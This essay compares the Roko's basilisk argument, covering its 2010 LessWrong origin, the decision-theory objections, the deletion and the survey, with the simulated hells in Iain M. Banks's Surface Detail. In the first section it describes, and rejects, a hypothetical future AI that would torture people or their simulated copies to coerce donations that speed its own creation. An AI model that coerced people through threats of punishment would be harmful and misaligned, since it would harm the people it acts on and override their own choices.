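# Roko's Basilisk and the Virtual Hells of Iain M. Banks's Surface Detail

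## What did Roko's post argue, and why was the argument rejected?

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a benevolent and very powerful future AI would have reason to punish people who knew it might one day exist and did not do enough to create it. A user named Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had founded a year earlier. Three months later, Iain M. Banks published *Surface Detail*, a science fiction novel in which civilisations run simulated hells for the recorded minds of their dead. A few forum commenters have mentioned the two together. Any comparison depends on whether the threat of punishment inside a computer can change what people do, and whether the person inside the computer could suffer.

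Both the argument and the novel draw on several ideas. Uploading means copying a mind from a brain into a computer that then runs it. A simulated person is someone whose mind runs as a computation, whether a machine copied it from a brain or reconstructed it from other evidence, such as letters and recordings. Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an action that one may later have no reason to carry out. A government that vows never to pay ransoms has precommitted if it can make itself keep the vow when a hostage's life is at stake. An acausal threat is one that nobody delivers, made by a threatener who has no physical influence on the target. It works only if the target predicts how the threatener will behave and acts on the prediction.

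### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko was then an intern at Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On 22 July he wrote about the strain on the institute's donors, some of whose partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. The next day, in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", he proposed a cheap way for such donors to do their duty. Much of what outsiders know about the post comes from *Roko's basilisk*, a long article on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki whose editors have little patience with LessWrong.

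The argument starts from the AI that the institute hoped to build. It would act on what Yudkowsky called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. More than 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI could save many of them, so by its own values, arriving even one day sooner would matter a great deal. Donations might bring it sooner. In 2010 a few people understood this, and most of them gave only part of what they could.

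Roko then supposed that the AI might have precommitted to punish everyone who knew about existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity) and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. The punishment would come after the AI existed, but donors who foresaw it would give more beforehand, and the AI would arrive earlier. People who had never heard of the risks would not be punished, since the threat could not have influenced them. People who had considered the possibility of punishment were in the worst position, because the AI could exploit their predictions of what it would do.

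This last step seemed to make the post itself dangerous to read, which is why one commenter compared the idea to the "basilisk" in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image that kills whoever looks at it. Another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

Roko's proposed way out was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give any winnings to AI research. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favours, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor who did this would therefore win and give away the money in some branch, and Roko thought this would count as keeping their side of the bargain. When someone asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

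Roko argued that if people built an AI based on coherent extrapolated volition, it would punish them, so they should not build it. He called the punishment unjust and wanted the institute to replace that design with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When a commenter objected that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than raise money, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Many later writers have nonetheless taken the post for an attempt to frighten people into donating, a misreading that Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, corrected in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). Bensinger found websites repeating that someone had used the argument to solicit support for AI research, but none that named a person who had done so.

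### Living donors and simulated copies

The retellings also changed who is punished. In the core passage of the post, the AI's arrival brings "fun and plenty" for people who ignored the problem and "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers". Roko suggested that this fraction would be the least generous half. These are donors alive in 2010 who live to see the AI, and the passage doesn't describe anyone being resurrected.

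The post did involve simulation. According to the summary in *Roko's basilisk*, Roko speculated that the AI might simulate donors, at first to predict what they would do. It would then put pressure on a particular donor by making the simulated one suffer for whatever it had predicted, and the real donor, foreseeing this, would give more. RationalWiki's editors, explaining the idea in their own words, go further. They say that the person may have died centuries before, and that the AI punishes a replica it has worked out by deduction. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, the AI coerces you by threatening to clone you and torture the clone. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, an article for the science news site IFLScience, quotes the philosopher Isabel Millar, in whose account the AI would "recreate a simulation of you to torture for all eternity".

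The shift makes the threat depend on the extra assumption that a copy's pain would somehow be the donor's own, which many people doubt. A donor who expects to be alive when the AI arrives has an ordinary selfish reason to fear it, but one who expects to be long dead has that reason only if the assumption is true.

Part of the confusion arises because readers have relied on copies of the post. Yudkowsky deleted the original, and Roko later deleted everything else he had written on the site. Even the anthropologist Beth Singler cites the RationalWiki copy in her journal article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*.

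### Why punishing would gain the AI nothing

LessWrong users immediately raised the main objection, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose the AI loses 1 unit of whatever it values by punishing a reader and gains 100 by arriving earlier. The table shows the AI's gain or loss.

| | AI punishes readers who did not help | AI punishes nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Reader helps only if punishment is really coming | 100 | 0 |
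| Reader ignores threats | −1 | 0 |

The AI gains nothing by punishing a reader whose policy is to ignore threats, and it still loses 1, so it does better to leave that reader alone. Even with a more timid reader, the AI can't punish anyone until it exists, and by then punishment can't change who helped or when the AI arrived, so the AI would lose 1 for nothing.

The point about timing assumes causal decision theory, in which an agent weighs only what its own act would cause. Yudkowsky had proposed a rival, timeless decision theory, in which an agent should choose as if its decision also determined the output of every copy or accurate prediction of its reasoning. The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If a player faces an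 exact copy of itself, causal decision theory still recommends betrayal, because one player's move does not cause the other's. Timeless decision theory recommends cooperation, because the copy will make the same move and both players do better by cooperating than by betraying each other.

Roko applied this reasoning to two agents who exist at different times. Suppose a donor has the complete program of the future AI and can read in it whether the AI will punish the ungenerous. What the donor does today then depends on what the program contains, though nobody has run it yet. If the AI reasons causally, the donor will find no instruction to punish, since the AI gains nothing by punishing people for the past. An AI that reasons timelessly treats its decision as determining what the donor reads. It compares the 100 in the top row of the table with the 0 beside it, and it may keep the instruction.

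So the point about timing does not defeat the argument on its own, as Yudkowsky admitted in a 2014 Reddit comment. He objected instead that no human has the AI's program or anything close to it. As far as he could tell, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. An AI that wants help would also rather have people believe in the punishment than spend anything on carrying it out, so the donor would need very good grounds for thinking that it was not bluffing. Two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might be that confident, but Yudkowsky did not think a person could be.

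Punishment is worthwhile to the AI only if its real policy changes the reader's behaviour. With the invented figures of 100 to gain from a reader's help and 1 to lose by punishing, a real intention to punish would need to raise the chance of help by only one percentage point, so the wastefulness of punishment is a weaker objection than it looks. But a reader who took fright in 2010 did so because of what Roko wrote, and would have been just as frightened if the AI that eventually arrives never punishes anyone. The AI's real policy therefore makes no difference to that reader's behaviour, and the AI loses 1 for every person it torments.

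Whether a target could simply ignore the threat is more disputed. Bensinger argued in the comments under his post that if agents can bind themselves to carry out threats, they should also be able to bind themselves to ignore them, and that rational agents have an incentive to punish blackmailers to discourage blackmail. One commenter replied that humans cannot reliably precommit to anything, and that an AI might precommit to disregard the donor's precommitment, in which case the donor would gain nothing from it. Bensinger granted that some decision theories probably do let agents blackmail each other acausally, and that no one had formally shown which ones. That uncertainty gives little support to Roko's version, which still requires a human who can tell a real threat from a bluff by an AI that does not exist.

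Other objections concern the choice of this particular AI. Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero, and said that if he expected a design to behave that way, he would build a different one. He also pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. A donor who obeys one imaginary AI may anger another, and has no evidence about which is more likely. Roko accepted this objection in 2020. *Roko's basilisk* records that he compared his argument to Pascal's wager and said that the same objection defeats both.

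### The deletion and the five-year ban

Yudkowsky responded by calling Roko an idiot and telling readers, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, since only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through. Within four hours he had deleted the post and the whole discussion. He wrote in his notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had reported that one person at the institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Felton wrongly attributes this remark to Yudkowsky, who was quoting Roko.

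According to Bensinger's summary, Yudkowsky later said he did not want more people to become obsessed with the argument and lose sleep. He feared that some variant of it might work, even though he thought Roko's version plainly wrong. He was also furious that Roko had promptly published an idea he believed would get its readers tortured. On this account the plausibility of the basilisk hardly mattered, because spreading it could do no one any good.

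A critic in the same thread found this too convenient, and argued that Yudkowsky's words in 2010 showed that he thought the argument could be made to work and was frightened by it. The original comment gives the critic some support, because Yudkowsky wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things. But he also wrote that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough detail for it to succeed. That reads more like worry about a family of arguments than belief in Roko's.

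The ban on discussing the subject lasted until October 2015 and backfired by drawing attention to the idea. It also left RationalWiki as the main source on the idea for several years, and it hurt the people it was meant to protect. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the deleted threads were largely counterarguments, which anxious readers could no longer find, so some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help instead. Yudkowsky later called the removal of the post "a huge mistake". Roko left the site and wrote some months later that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

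Outsiders inferred from the ban that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk. Bensinger replied that commenters had promptly rejected Roko's argument, and that journalists who described a frightened community had not asked how many of its members accepted the reasoning. Some respondents thought he was too lenient toward the forum. One granted that almost nobody accepted the argument as Roko had presented it, but said that many users had found a similar argument plausible and that this was embarrassing enough.

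*Roko's basilisk* reports a 2016 survey of readers of LessWrong and related blogs in which 142 people (8.8%) said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, another 189 (11.8%) said they had but "only because I worry about everything", and 1,275 (79.4%) said they had not. Respondents selected themselves, so these percentages cannot be generalized to the whole readership, and the question covered even a moment's unease. The survey also asked whether Roko's argument was correct. Seventy-five people said yes, 339 said yes but thought that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 said no. Of the 804 who said how long they had worried, 711 put their longest spell at an hour or less, and four said it had lasted years.

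## How do the hells in Surface Detail work, and who defends them?

The hells in *Surface Detail* are already running when the story opens. Living societies built them for their own dead, and no AI imposed them to secure its own creation. The account below gives away the plot, including the ending.

The novel is part of a series about the Culture, a galaxy-spanning civilisation of humans and AIs where goods are so plentiful that nobody needs money. The Culture interferes in less developed societies for what it believes is their own good, and it abhors torture.

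### From recorded minds to hells

Many civilisations in the novel can make a mind-state, Banks's word for a complete recording of a person's mind. One device that does this is the neural lace, which grows along with the brain and copies it. After the body dies, a machine can run the latest recording in a new body or a simulated place, and the person loses only the memories formed since that recording. Early in the book, the industrialist Joiler Veppers murders Lededje Y'breq, a young woman he owns as a slave. Years before, a Culture ship had secretly put a lace in her head. She wakes aboard another Culture ship, free, and sets off home to kill him.

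Many societies that can record everyone run simulated afterlives for their dead. *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, quotes Banks's descriptions of several. Some are endless holiday resorts with sex, sport and shopping, and others suit philosophers. In one kind, the dead slowly dissolve into the information around them. People who stay in an afterlife for very long tend to get bored or go mad.

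Banks developed the idea of the hells from an earlier novel, *Look to Windward*, in which a species called the Chelgrians had built a working version of its religion's heaven. In an interview with Conyers (2011), *In conversation with David Conyers*, he said he had come to think that most advanced societies would do something similar, and that it was then natural to wonder about hell. He assumed that very few would be sadistic enough to build one, but in *Surface Detail* enough of them do to divide the galaxy.

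These societies usually model their hell on the one in their own tradition. Hibbert (2012), reviewing the novel for a libertarian science fiction society, writes that many of them sentence people to spend time there. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, the demons in the hell Banks describes most fully are all copies of a few sadistic people. The most powerful AIs in the book, the Culture's Minds, belong to the society that most wants the hells gone.

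### Prin and Chay

That hell belongs to the Pavuleans, a species that looks something like elephants with two trunks. Gizmodo's *In Iain M. Banks' Surface Detail, a real war over virtual Hells* explains that Pavulean politicians deny it exists, but Martin Wisse's review *Surface Detail* adds that believers in danger of backsliding get virtual tours. Two academics, Prin and Chay, have copies of their minds sent inside while they are still alive, to prove that the hell is real and that the dead suffer in it.

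They find a mill built of bones. Its wheel turns on cartilage threaded with the nerves of the condemned, so every turn hurts them. By the time they reach the exit, Chay has lost her mind and could not testify, and Prin escapes without her. Outside, technicians restore another Chay from an earlier recording, and she thinks he made the right choice. Prin describes the hell to the Pavulean parliament, although politicians who support the hell offer to release the Chay still inside if he backs down.

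Chay has come to believe that hell is the only reality and that her former life was a delusion. Because she hopes for nothing, her tormentors can't disappoint her, so they give her a different life as a nun in a quiet simulated convent. Time in the hells runs fast, and she spends decades in the convent while weeks pass outside. Then the demon in charge takes her back and makes her an angel who may kill one inmate a day, permanently. Brody (2011), in *Surface Details by Iain M. Banks*, quotes her protest that "real death is a blessing in Hell", to which the demon answers that this is the point.

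Anyone else who dies in this hell wakes up in it again. Torture victims in the physical world know that death will eventually end their suffering. The Pavulean hell removes that limit, then allows very few inmates a final death. If a hell held a million inmates, one killing a day would give each of them a one-in-a-million chance of release every morning, and emptying the place would take about 2,700 years even if nobody new arrived. Brody points out that Chay's visits make the others suffer more, because they now hope she will kill them and are disappointed when she doesn't. But the people she kills do escape the hell, so she has a reason to keep doing what the demon wants.

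A hell without release can't reform anyone either, since an inmate who has changed still can't leave. So its defenders must justify it by its benefit to the living, by what the dead deserve, or by religious duty.

### The case for hell and the case against

The Pavulean politician who argues with Prin defends the hell as a way to frighten the living into behaving well. The critic Abigail Nussbaum, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, quotes his claim that his people need the threat of punishment after death "to keep us from behaving like mere beasts in this existence". On this view, the suffering of those inside is necessary for public order.

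Other defenders appeal to faith. SciFiBloggers' *Surface Detail* quotes the narrator's remark that "some faiths insisted on" hells, and Allbery (2026) writes in *Surface Detail* that some civilisations consider them integral to their religion or their idea of themselves. These believers never claimed that hell improves anyone's conduct, so evidence that it doesn't would not trouble them.

The argument from order fits badly with how Pavulean politicians behave. If fear of hell keeps people in line, Prin's proof that hell is real ought to help, but they try to buy him off. Perhaps rumours and guided tours frighten the public enough, while a full account of the mill might turn people against whoever runs hell. In that case, it is the belief in hell that deters people, and most of the torture is unnecessary. A defender could reply that nobody could keep up the bluff for long, because someone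 like Prin would eventually get in and find hell empty. That is fair, but it justifies only enough torture to keep the threat credible, which is a good deal less than torturing all of the condemned for ever.

The opponents hold that torture is wrong whatever it deters. Norman quotes the narrator on the Culture's "particularly dim view of torture". The Culture extends this view to torture in simulations and will damage its own interests to uphold it. Banks told Conyers that he was entirely against torture, and that it had been on his mind since it became clear that the West was using it after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

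Reviewers have found the premise believable but the debate thin. In *Surface Detail by Iain M Banks review*, Alderman finds it all too plausible that some societies would build a place of torment to threaten their citizens. She compares it with the "Hell houses" in which some fundamentalist Christians try to terrify teenagers into obedience. For her, the novel also raises the question of whether threats or promises hold a society together better. Examined Worlds' *Review of Surface Detail by Iain M Banks* (2015) likewise raises the question of whether people need the threat of hell to behave, or whether hell is simply another form of cruelty.

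Nussbaum complains that Banks makes the question too easy. He treats the hells as self-evidently evil and never tells the reader who goes there or for what crimes. The inmates he shows are either blameless, like Chay, or pitiable. She thinks he also overlooks an argument for the hells that doesn't depend on deterrence. The villain, Veppers, is a rapist and murderer whom no court will punish, and some people would take a little comfort in the thought that he will be punished after death. No character in the novel makes this argument.

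The argument from desert would still have to answer an objection that SciFiBloggers finds missing from the book, that no finite wrongdoing can deserve infinite punishment. The reviewer cites the traditional Christian answer, that sin offends God's infinite holiness, but notes that some of the novel's pro-hell characters may not believe in God at all. Without God, the argument might justify sending Veppers to a hell for a long time, but hardly for eternity. It would not justify a hell where everyone who dies is revived and no release date is set.

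Critics also disagree about whether the novel's target is religion. Banks told Parsons (2010), in *Sci-Fi Writer Iain Banks Talks Surface Detail's Hell, Creationist Heresy*, that hell was "a sick idea" and that he was aiming at superstition in general as well as at the Catholic Church. Norman reads the hells as a bitter attack on religions that tyrannise their followers with threats of torture after death. Nussbaum finds such readings reductive. She argues that once a society can build hell, hell becomes a social policy, and its existence reflects civil society more than faith. The Pavulean plot largely supports her view. Prin makes his case to a parliament, and his opponents respond with a theory of public order and offer him a deal.

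### The War in Heaven

Civilisations that had hells and those that wanted to abolish them were close to an ordinary war. To prevent it, they agreed to fight in simulation, under fixed rules, and to let the winner decide what happened to the hells. This conflict, the War in Heaven, has gone on for decades when the novel opens. The Culture openly favours abolition but stays out of the fighting and has promised to accept the result. Norman overlooks this official neutrality in stating that the Culture has vowed to destroy the hells.

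Readers follow the war through Vatueil, a soldier on the anti-hell side. He first appears in the siege of a castle, where the enemy captures, tortures and executes him. His side then retrieves his mind-state and sends it to another battle. He dies and returns so often that he loses count, and he eventually rises high enough to help set policy.

By then his side is losing. Its leaders try to hack the simulation and rig the result. When that fails, they conspire with several other species to destroy the physical computers that run the hells.

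*Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata*, an essay about Banks's next Culture novel, notes that using force to settle a political dispute has sometimes been called an "appeal to heaven". Such an appeal is weak here because victory in a simulated battle shows only who is better at simulated battles, and someone who thinks the hells intolerable will still think so after a defeat. Both sides had tried to precommit to accepting the outcome, but nobody could make the losers keep their word once a real attack looked feasible.

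The cheating also fits poorly with the opponents' main principle. They refuse to weigh torture against its benefits, but they break a solemn agreement and start a conflict in which people die because the benefits seem large enough. In an interview reprinted in GamesRadar+'s *From The Archives*, Banks said he did not accept that anyone ever has to do bad things to achieve good ones, though he conceded that the Culture sometimes acts otherwise. Yet he lets the cheats' scheme succeed, which treats them more favourably than that principle would allow.

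### Veppers's business

It works because most of the hells are in one place. Veppers is the richest man in the Sichultian Enablement, a minor civilisation of several planets, and his family made its first fortune in multiplayer games. Late in the book, readers learn that he also provides the hardware for other species' hells. Over about a century, the business has gathered roughly 70% of all the hells, and the machines that run them are on his country estate.

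Nothing suggests that Veppers believes in hell or enjoys what happens there. Banks told Conyers that Veppers is not a sadist but is completely selfish, with no conscience, and will do anything to advance his own interests. He treats the hells as a set of contracts. Those contracts will be worthless if the anti-hell side wins the war, and he has no ordinary way out of them. He therefore secretly arranges an attack on his own estate, which will destroy the machines that run the hells and release him from his obligations, and plans for the Culture to take the blame.

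The Culture's agents appear to try to stop the attack while making sure it succeeds, and they expose Veppers's part in it. He is at his mansion when the attack comes. Lededje finds him there, and he dies.

The designers meant the punishment to last for ever, but it ends because Veppers no longer wants to host the hells. Banks said in the interview on GamesRadar+ that a virtual afterlife belongs to the material galaxy and still has "an off-switch". Vanderbeke (2024), in *The Digital Hereafter*, an article on uploaded minds in fiction, finds the same dependence in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, where the copies of dead people have no legal rights and rely on outsiders to keep them running. The dead in Banks's hells are worse off, since the outsiders who maintain them are paid to keep them in pain. The condemned cannot leave, and the eternity their religion promises depends on a contract with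 Veppers.

Destroying the machines also destroys the people running on them, unless copies of them exist elsewhere. Anyone who agrees with Chay about real death would consider that a rescue. Chay gets out of hell in the last chapter.

The attack could not have ended the hells by itself. About 30% of them were elsewhere, and any society that wanted its hell back could have built a new one. According to TV Tropes, running hells became reviled across the galaxy after the events at Veppers's mansion, and the practice gradually stopped.

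## Why do people mention the two together, and how alike are they?

On 15 June 2014, MetaFilter users discussed Roko's basilisk in a thread headed *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*. Martin Wisse wrote that a future copy of him would not be him, so he didn't care whether some deranged AI tortured it. He then added that he found the idea in *Surface Detail* "far more worrying". He reasoned that if computers become powerful enough for people to live on in them after death, they will also be powerful enough to run a hell for those people. Wisse's review of the novel calls the idea horrifying but all too plausible.

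The other pairing comes from a LessWrong discussion of Slate's 2014 article about the basilisk. One commenter said that *Surface Detail* had disturbed them, although they thought the basilisk ridiculous. They knew that nobody could build a simulated hell yet, but found it unpleasant to be reminded of the possibility. Another commenter found Banks's hell ugly and vulgar, and had been bothered more by other scenes in his books.

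There are few other recorded mentions of the two together, and there seems to be no essay or scholarly paper comparing them, though some published work comes close. In *Zuckerberg's Basilisk*, Gorcenski extends the thought experiment to digital life after death. *Digital Souls and Virtual Afterlives in the Culture Series* (Norman, 2013) devotes a chapter to Banks's afterlives. On MetaFilter, the novel was one of many references, along with Greg Egan, Stanisław Lem, Ted Chiang and another Culture novel, *The Hydrogen Sonata*. Eight users favourited Wisse's remark, while 26 favourited a comment that called the basilisk the old doctrine of hell with an AI in place of God.

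Both people who mentioned the two together did so to contrast them. They dismissed the basilisk but were bothered by the novel. Fearing the basilisk requires accepting an argument about how an AI would reason, while a reader can fear a virtual hell just by thinking that the technology will exist and that somebody will want to use it to create one.

The audiences probably overlap a good deal. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, collect praise for Banks from Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of two leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. They single out other Culture novels, such as *Excession* and *The Player of Games*, but with so many Banks readers around AI, someone has probably mentioned *Surface Detail* in a conversation about the basilisk.

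### Whether a story is evidence

The LessWrong commenters also discussed why a story would frighten someone who doesn't believe it. One had reacted similarly to the description of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. This commenter had always thought hell wildly improbable, but it felt more likely after reading Joyce, as if the novel had been evidence. Another replied that people give too much weight to possibilities they meet in compelling fiction, and that a plausible story has too many details to be probable.

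The reasoning behind that reply is that each detail added to a prediction gives it one more way to be wrong. If a prediction has five parts, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole has only about a 33% chance of coming true. But the details also make the prediction easier to picture, and therefore easier to believe.

The basilisk is improbable because it needs many things to be true at once. Somebody must build a very powerful AI that is benevolent in a particular way, cares who gave money decades earlier, can find or rebuild those people, and decides that hurting them is worthwhile. *Surface Detail*, read as a prediction, is far less likely still. But Wisse's worry leaves out the Pavuleans, Veppers and the war, and keeps only the idea that people who can run minds may mistreat them. A reader who had never considered this idea could reasonably take it more seriously after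 finishing the book, because it is sensible. The horror of the bone mill should not make it any more convincing.

### Which came first

The post and the novel appeared within eleven weeks of each other, but the dates make it very unlikely that one borrowed from the other. According to a fan's report in Gizmodo's *Iain M. Banks Has Finished His New Culture Novel, "Surface Detail"*, Banks had finished the first draft the week before Eastercon, the British science fiction convention held over Easter. That was around the end of March 2010, nearly four months before Roko's post of 23 July. An early blurb on the same page already included the words "where there are Heavens, Hells soon follow". The publisher had released the cover by 23 June, as The Wertzone's *Cover art for Iain Banks's new CULTURE novel* (2010) shows.

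In an email interview that Roberts (2014) conducted between April and June 2010, Banks mentioned a second draft to come, so he could in principle have changed something after 23 July. But he would have had to find a post that Yudkowsky deleted within hours, or a copy of it, and he told Roberts that he was "not terribly interested" in debates about AI. He also had little time left, because the novel came out in Britain on 7 October. Orbit's *Busy publication week for Iain M. Banks* (2010) reports that he signed copies for a crowd at the bookshop Forbidden Planet that day. According to GamesRadar+'s *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, the magazine *SFX* had already given the novel four stars, in the issue before the one that went on sale on 20 October.

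There is no sign that Roko took the idea from Banks. He might have seen the novel's blurb, but it describes a war between afterlives and doesn't mention an AI that punishes people so that it will be created sooner. The wiki article *Roko's basilisk* says that Roko did not originate the ideas underlying his argument. Banks had been working towards his own ideas since *Look to Windward*, which the British Council's *Iain Banks* dates to 2000.

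Roko and Banks could both draw on many earlier stories of virtual torment. SF Encyclopedia's *Torture* lists examples in Alfred Bester's *The Stars My Destination*, from the 1950s, and Richard Morgan's *Altered Carbon* (2002), alongside *Surface Detail*. Two people who knew that literature could easily come up with a computerised hell in the same year without having heard of each other.

### Hell rebuilt by machine

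In Christian tradition, keeping the dead in existence and punishing them requires God. In the novel, a society does it with recordings and computers. In most retellings of the basilisk, an AI does it by reconstructing people from whatever traces they left. Both stories also give a practical reason for the torture, which is meant to make the living behave better in the novel and to make donors more generous in the basilisk.

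The basilisk came to resemble Banks's hells only as people retold it. In Roko's original post, the AI mostly punishes donors who are still alive when it arrives, which is closer to what a cruel government does than to an afterlife.

Banks and Roko also came to the idea of hell from different starting points. Banks started from religion and wanted to show what carrying out its threats would involve. He told Parsons that hell begins as a neat idea, but that a novelist has to think it through, and that even hell "would be bureaucratized". Roko started from a calculation about charity and the number of people who die each day.

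The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied how such a calculation could end up so close to theology. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* she treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own aims as a case of implicit religion, meaning beliefs and practices that work like religion among people who don't call them religious. This interests her because it happened in a community that wanted to perfect human reasoning and looked down on believers. In a 2016 conference abstract, she asks how members of forums like LessWrong distinguish themselves morally from religious people, rather than whether the argument is valid.

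Her approach explains why the basilisk felt so familiar to outsiders, and perhaps why it upset some insiders. She doesn't use it to argue that Roko was wrong, and it can't show that he was, since an argument may resemble a sermon and still be sound. The objections from decision theory have to be judged separately.

In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, makes claims about the basilisk that go further than the evidence allows. Epstein calls it "AI hell" and says it comes with the need to convert every nonbeliever on earth. But Roko's AI would spare people who had never heard of the risks, so anyone who believed in it and cared about their neighbours would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Epstein also calls the basilisk a larger or more influential community of belief than Way of the Future, a registered church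 for worshipping AI. Nobody ever organised a community around the basilisk, and most of the LessWrong readers who answered the 2016 survey had never worried about it.

### Pascal's wager and the rival AI

The title of Singler's article refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that it is prudent to believe in God. If God exists, a believer gains infinite happiness, and if not, the believer loses only a few worldly pleasures. Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, gives an infinite expected gain, so believing seems the better bet.

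The standard objection is that other gods are possible. One of them might reward honest doubters and send believers to hell. Both choices then carry some chance of infinite reward and some chance of infinite loss, so neither has a defined expected value.

Yudkowsky had raised the same objection to the basilisk, and a MetaFilter commenter added more imaginary punishers. A future AI might resent having been created and torture the people who helped. It might care only about results and punish everyone who didn't play a crucial part, or it might enjoy punishing. The commenter advised cancelling out all these imaginary punishers and acting for normal reasons. Another user imagined two AIs fighting over the universe, each punishing people who had worked on the other, so nobody could be safe.

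With finite punishments the objection becomes easier to weigh. Let *p* be the chance that an AI will punish you for not helping, and *q* the chance that one will punish you for helping. If either punishment would do you harm *H*, and helping costs you *c*, then fear gives you a reason to help only if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *c*.

If the two chances are equal, the left side is zero and paying isn't worth it. But if they differ, an enormous *H* magnifies the difference. If the harm is a million times the cost, paying is worth it whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than one in a million.

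There is some reason to think *p* is larger. *Why being simulated in an acausal trade scenario might have*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that AIs whose goals give people an incentive to create them are probably overrepresented among those that might be simulating us. An AI that punishes its own makers would have trouble finding people to build it. This answers the case of the AI that resents existing, but not that of the two warring AIs, since each of those also rewards its own supporters. A donor to one project would have to know which project will succeed and whether the winner will punish its rival's supporters. Nobody can estimate the difference to within one part in a million, or even say with confidence whether *p* is larger. The essay also argues that other incentives would work far better than the basilisk's, which is a reason to expect fewer basilisks.

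The objection has much less force against a hell that is already running. A Pavulean faces only one hell, built by the society that will hold their mind-state when they die, and no rival hell has a claim on it. While politicians deny that the hell exists, a Pavulean who is unsure has to guess, in something like Pascal's position. Once Prin has testified, anyone who believes him knows that the threat is real and can ask what to do about it.

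### The two as deterrents

Deterrence means changing what people do by making them expect punishment. The table compares the basilisk with the hell that Banks describes most fully.

| | Roko's basilisk | The Pavulean hell |
|---|---|---|
| Who punishes | An AI that does not exist yet | A society that already exists |
| For what | Knowing about the risks and giving too little | Banks never spells it out |
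| Who knows of the threat | People who have come across the argument | Most of the population, at least by rumour |
| What the punishment is for | An earlier arrival for the AI | Better behaviour among the living |
| Who can still change their conduct once it starts | Nobody, as far as the AI's arrival is concerned | Everyone still alive |

The last row matters most. A Pavulean born a century after the hell opened can hear what happened to earlier generations and behave better as a result. Torturing the dead may be monstrous, but it can deter each new generation, as its defenders want. Roko's AI has no one left to deter, because the only conduct its punishment was meant to change is over by the time the punishment starts.

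Punishing people who gave too little to help create the AI would not deter later people from the same offence, because nobody can fail to help create an AI that already exists. The example would only teach them that the AI punishes people who displease it. An AI that wanted to rule by fear might find that useful, but it would be an ordinary tyrant, and Roko's argument was about a benevolent AI.

Publicizing the two threats also has different effects. According to the hells' defenders, preaching about hell helps listeners by giving them a chance to mend their ways, but spreading the basilisk puts listeners at risk. If Yudkowsky was right that only detailed thought about the blackmail gives an AI a motive to carry it out, people could protect themselves by thinking about something else, whereas a condemned Pavulean goes to hell regardless of what they were thinking about.

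For a threat to work, people also have to know how to stay safe. If Roko's AI punishes the least generous half of donors, then half of them are in danger however much everyone gives, and each donor's safety depends on what the others give. Frightened donors would keep trying to give more than one another until they had nothing left. That might suit the AI, but it is just as likely to persuade people that trying is hopeless. The Pavulean threat may have a similar weakness, because good behaviour does little to keep people safe if many of the inmates did nothing wrong.

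A commenter in the MetaFilter thread recalled a closer fictional parallel to the basilisk, a Greg Egan story in which a gang threatens to torture a simulation of a man's wife. The real wife is unharmed, but the gang chose him because his psychological profile suggests that he couldn't ignore the threat. Unlike Roko's AI, these blackmailers exist, deliver their demand, and can see whether he pays.

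### A hell that nobody runs

Since fear depends on what people believe, a society might preach hell and never build it. The basilisk is an extreme case, because everyone who has feared it has feared something that no machine was running. It certainly frightened some people. The text that opened the MetaFilter thread reports that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives, so that no AI could reconstruct them. Their fear pushed them towards something useless to the AI, since hiding from it does nothing to bring it about sooner.

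*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, another LessWrong post, questions the forum's apparent consensus that acausal extortion fails on people. It is about whether knowing an argument can predictably change what people do, which is separate from whether the argument is sound. The distinction is fair, and preachers have long relied on it. But a threatener would need to predict the effects and could not, because people who heard of the basilisk reacted so differently. Some lost sleep or planned to disappear, while others made jokes or sided with the mob.

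Defenders of the hells could take this as support. They might say that an empty threat panics a few people and makes the rest laugh, whereas a hell that people can visit would make everyone behave. They could add that preaching is no longer enough. In the novel, as Hibbert describes it, advanced civilisations mostly outgrow belief in the soul. If only 20% of such a population would believe in a hell they had heard about, but 90% would believe in one they could tour, running it would persuade another 70%. This is probably the best case for building a hell, but politicians who deny that their hell exists can't use it.

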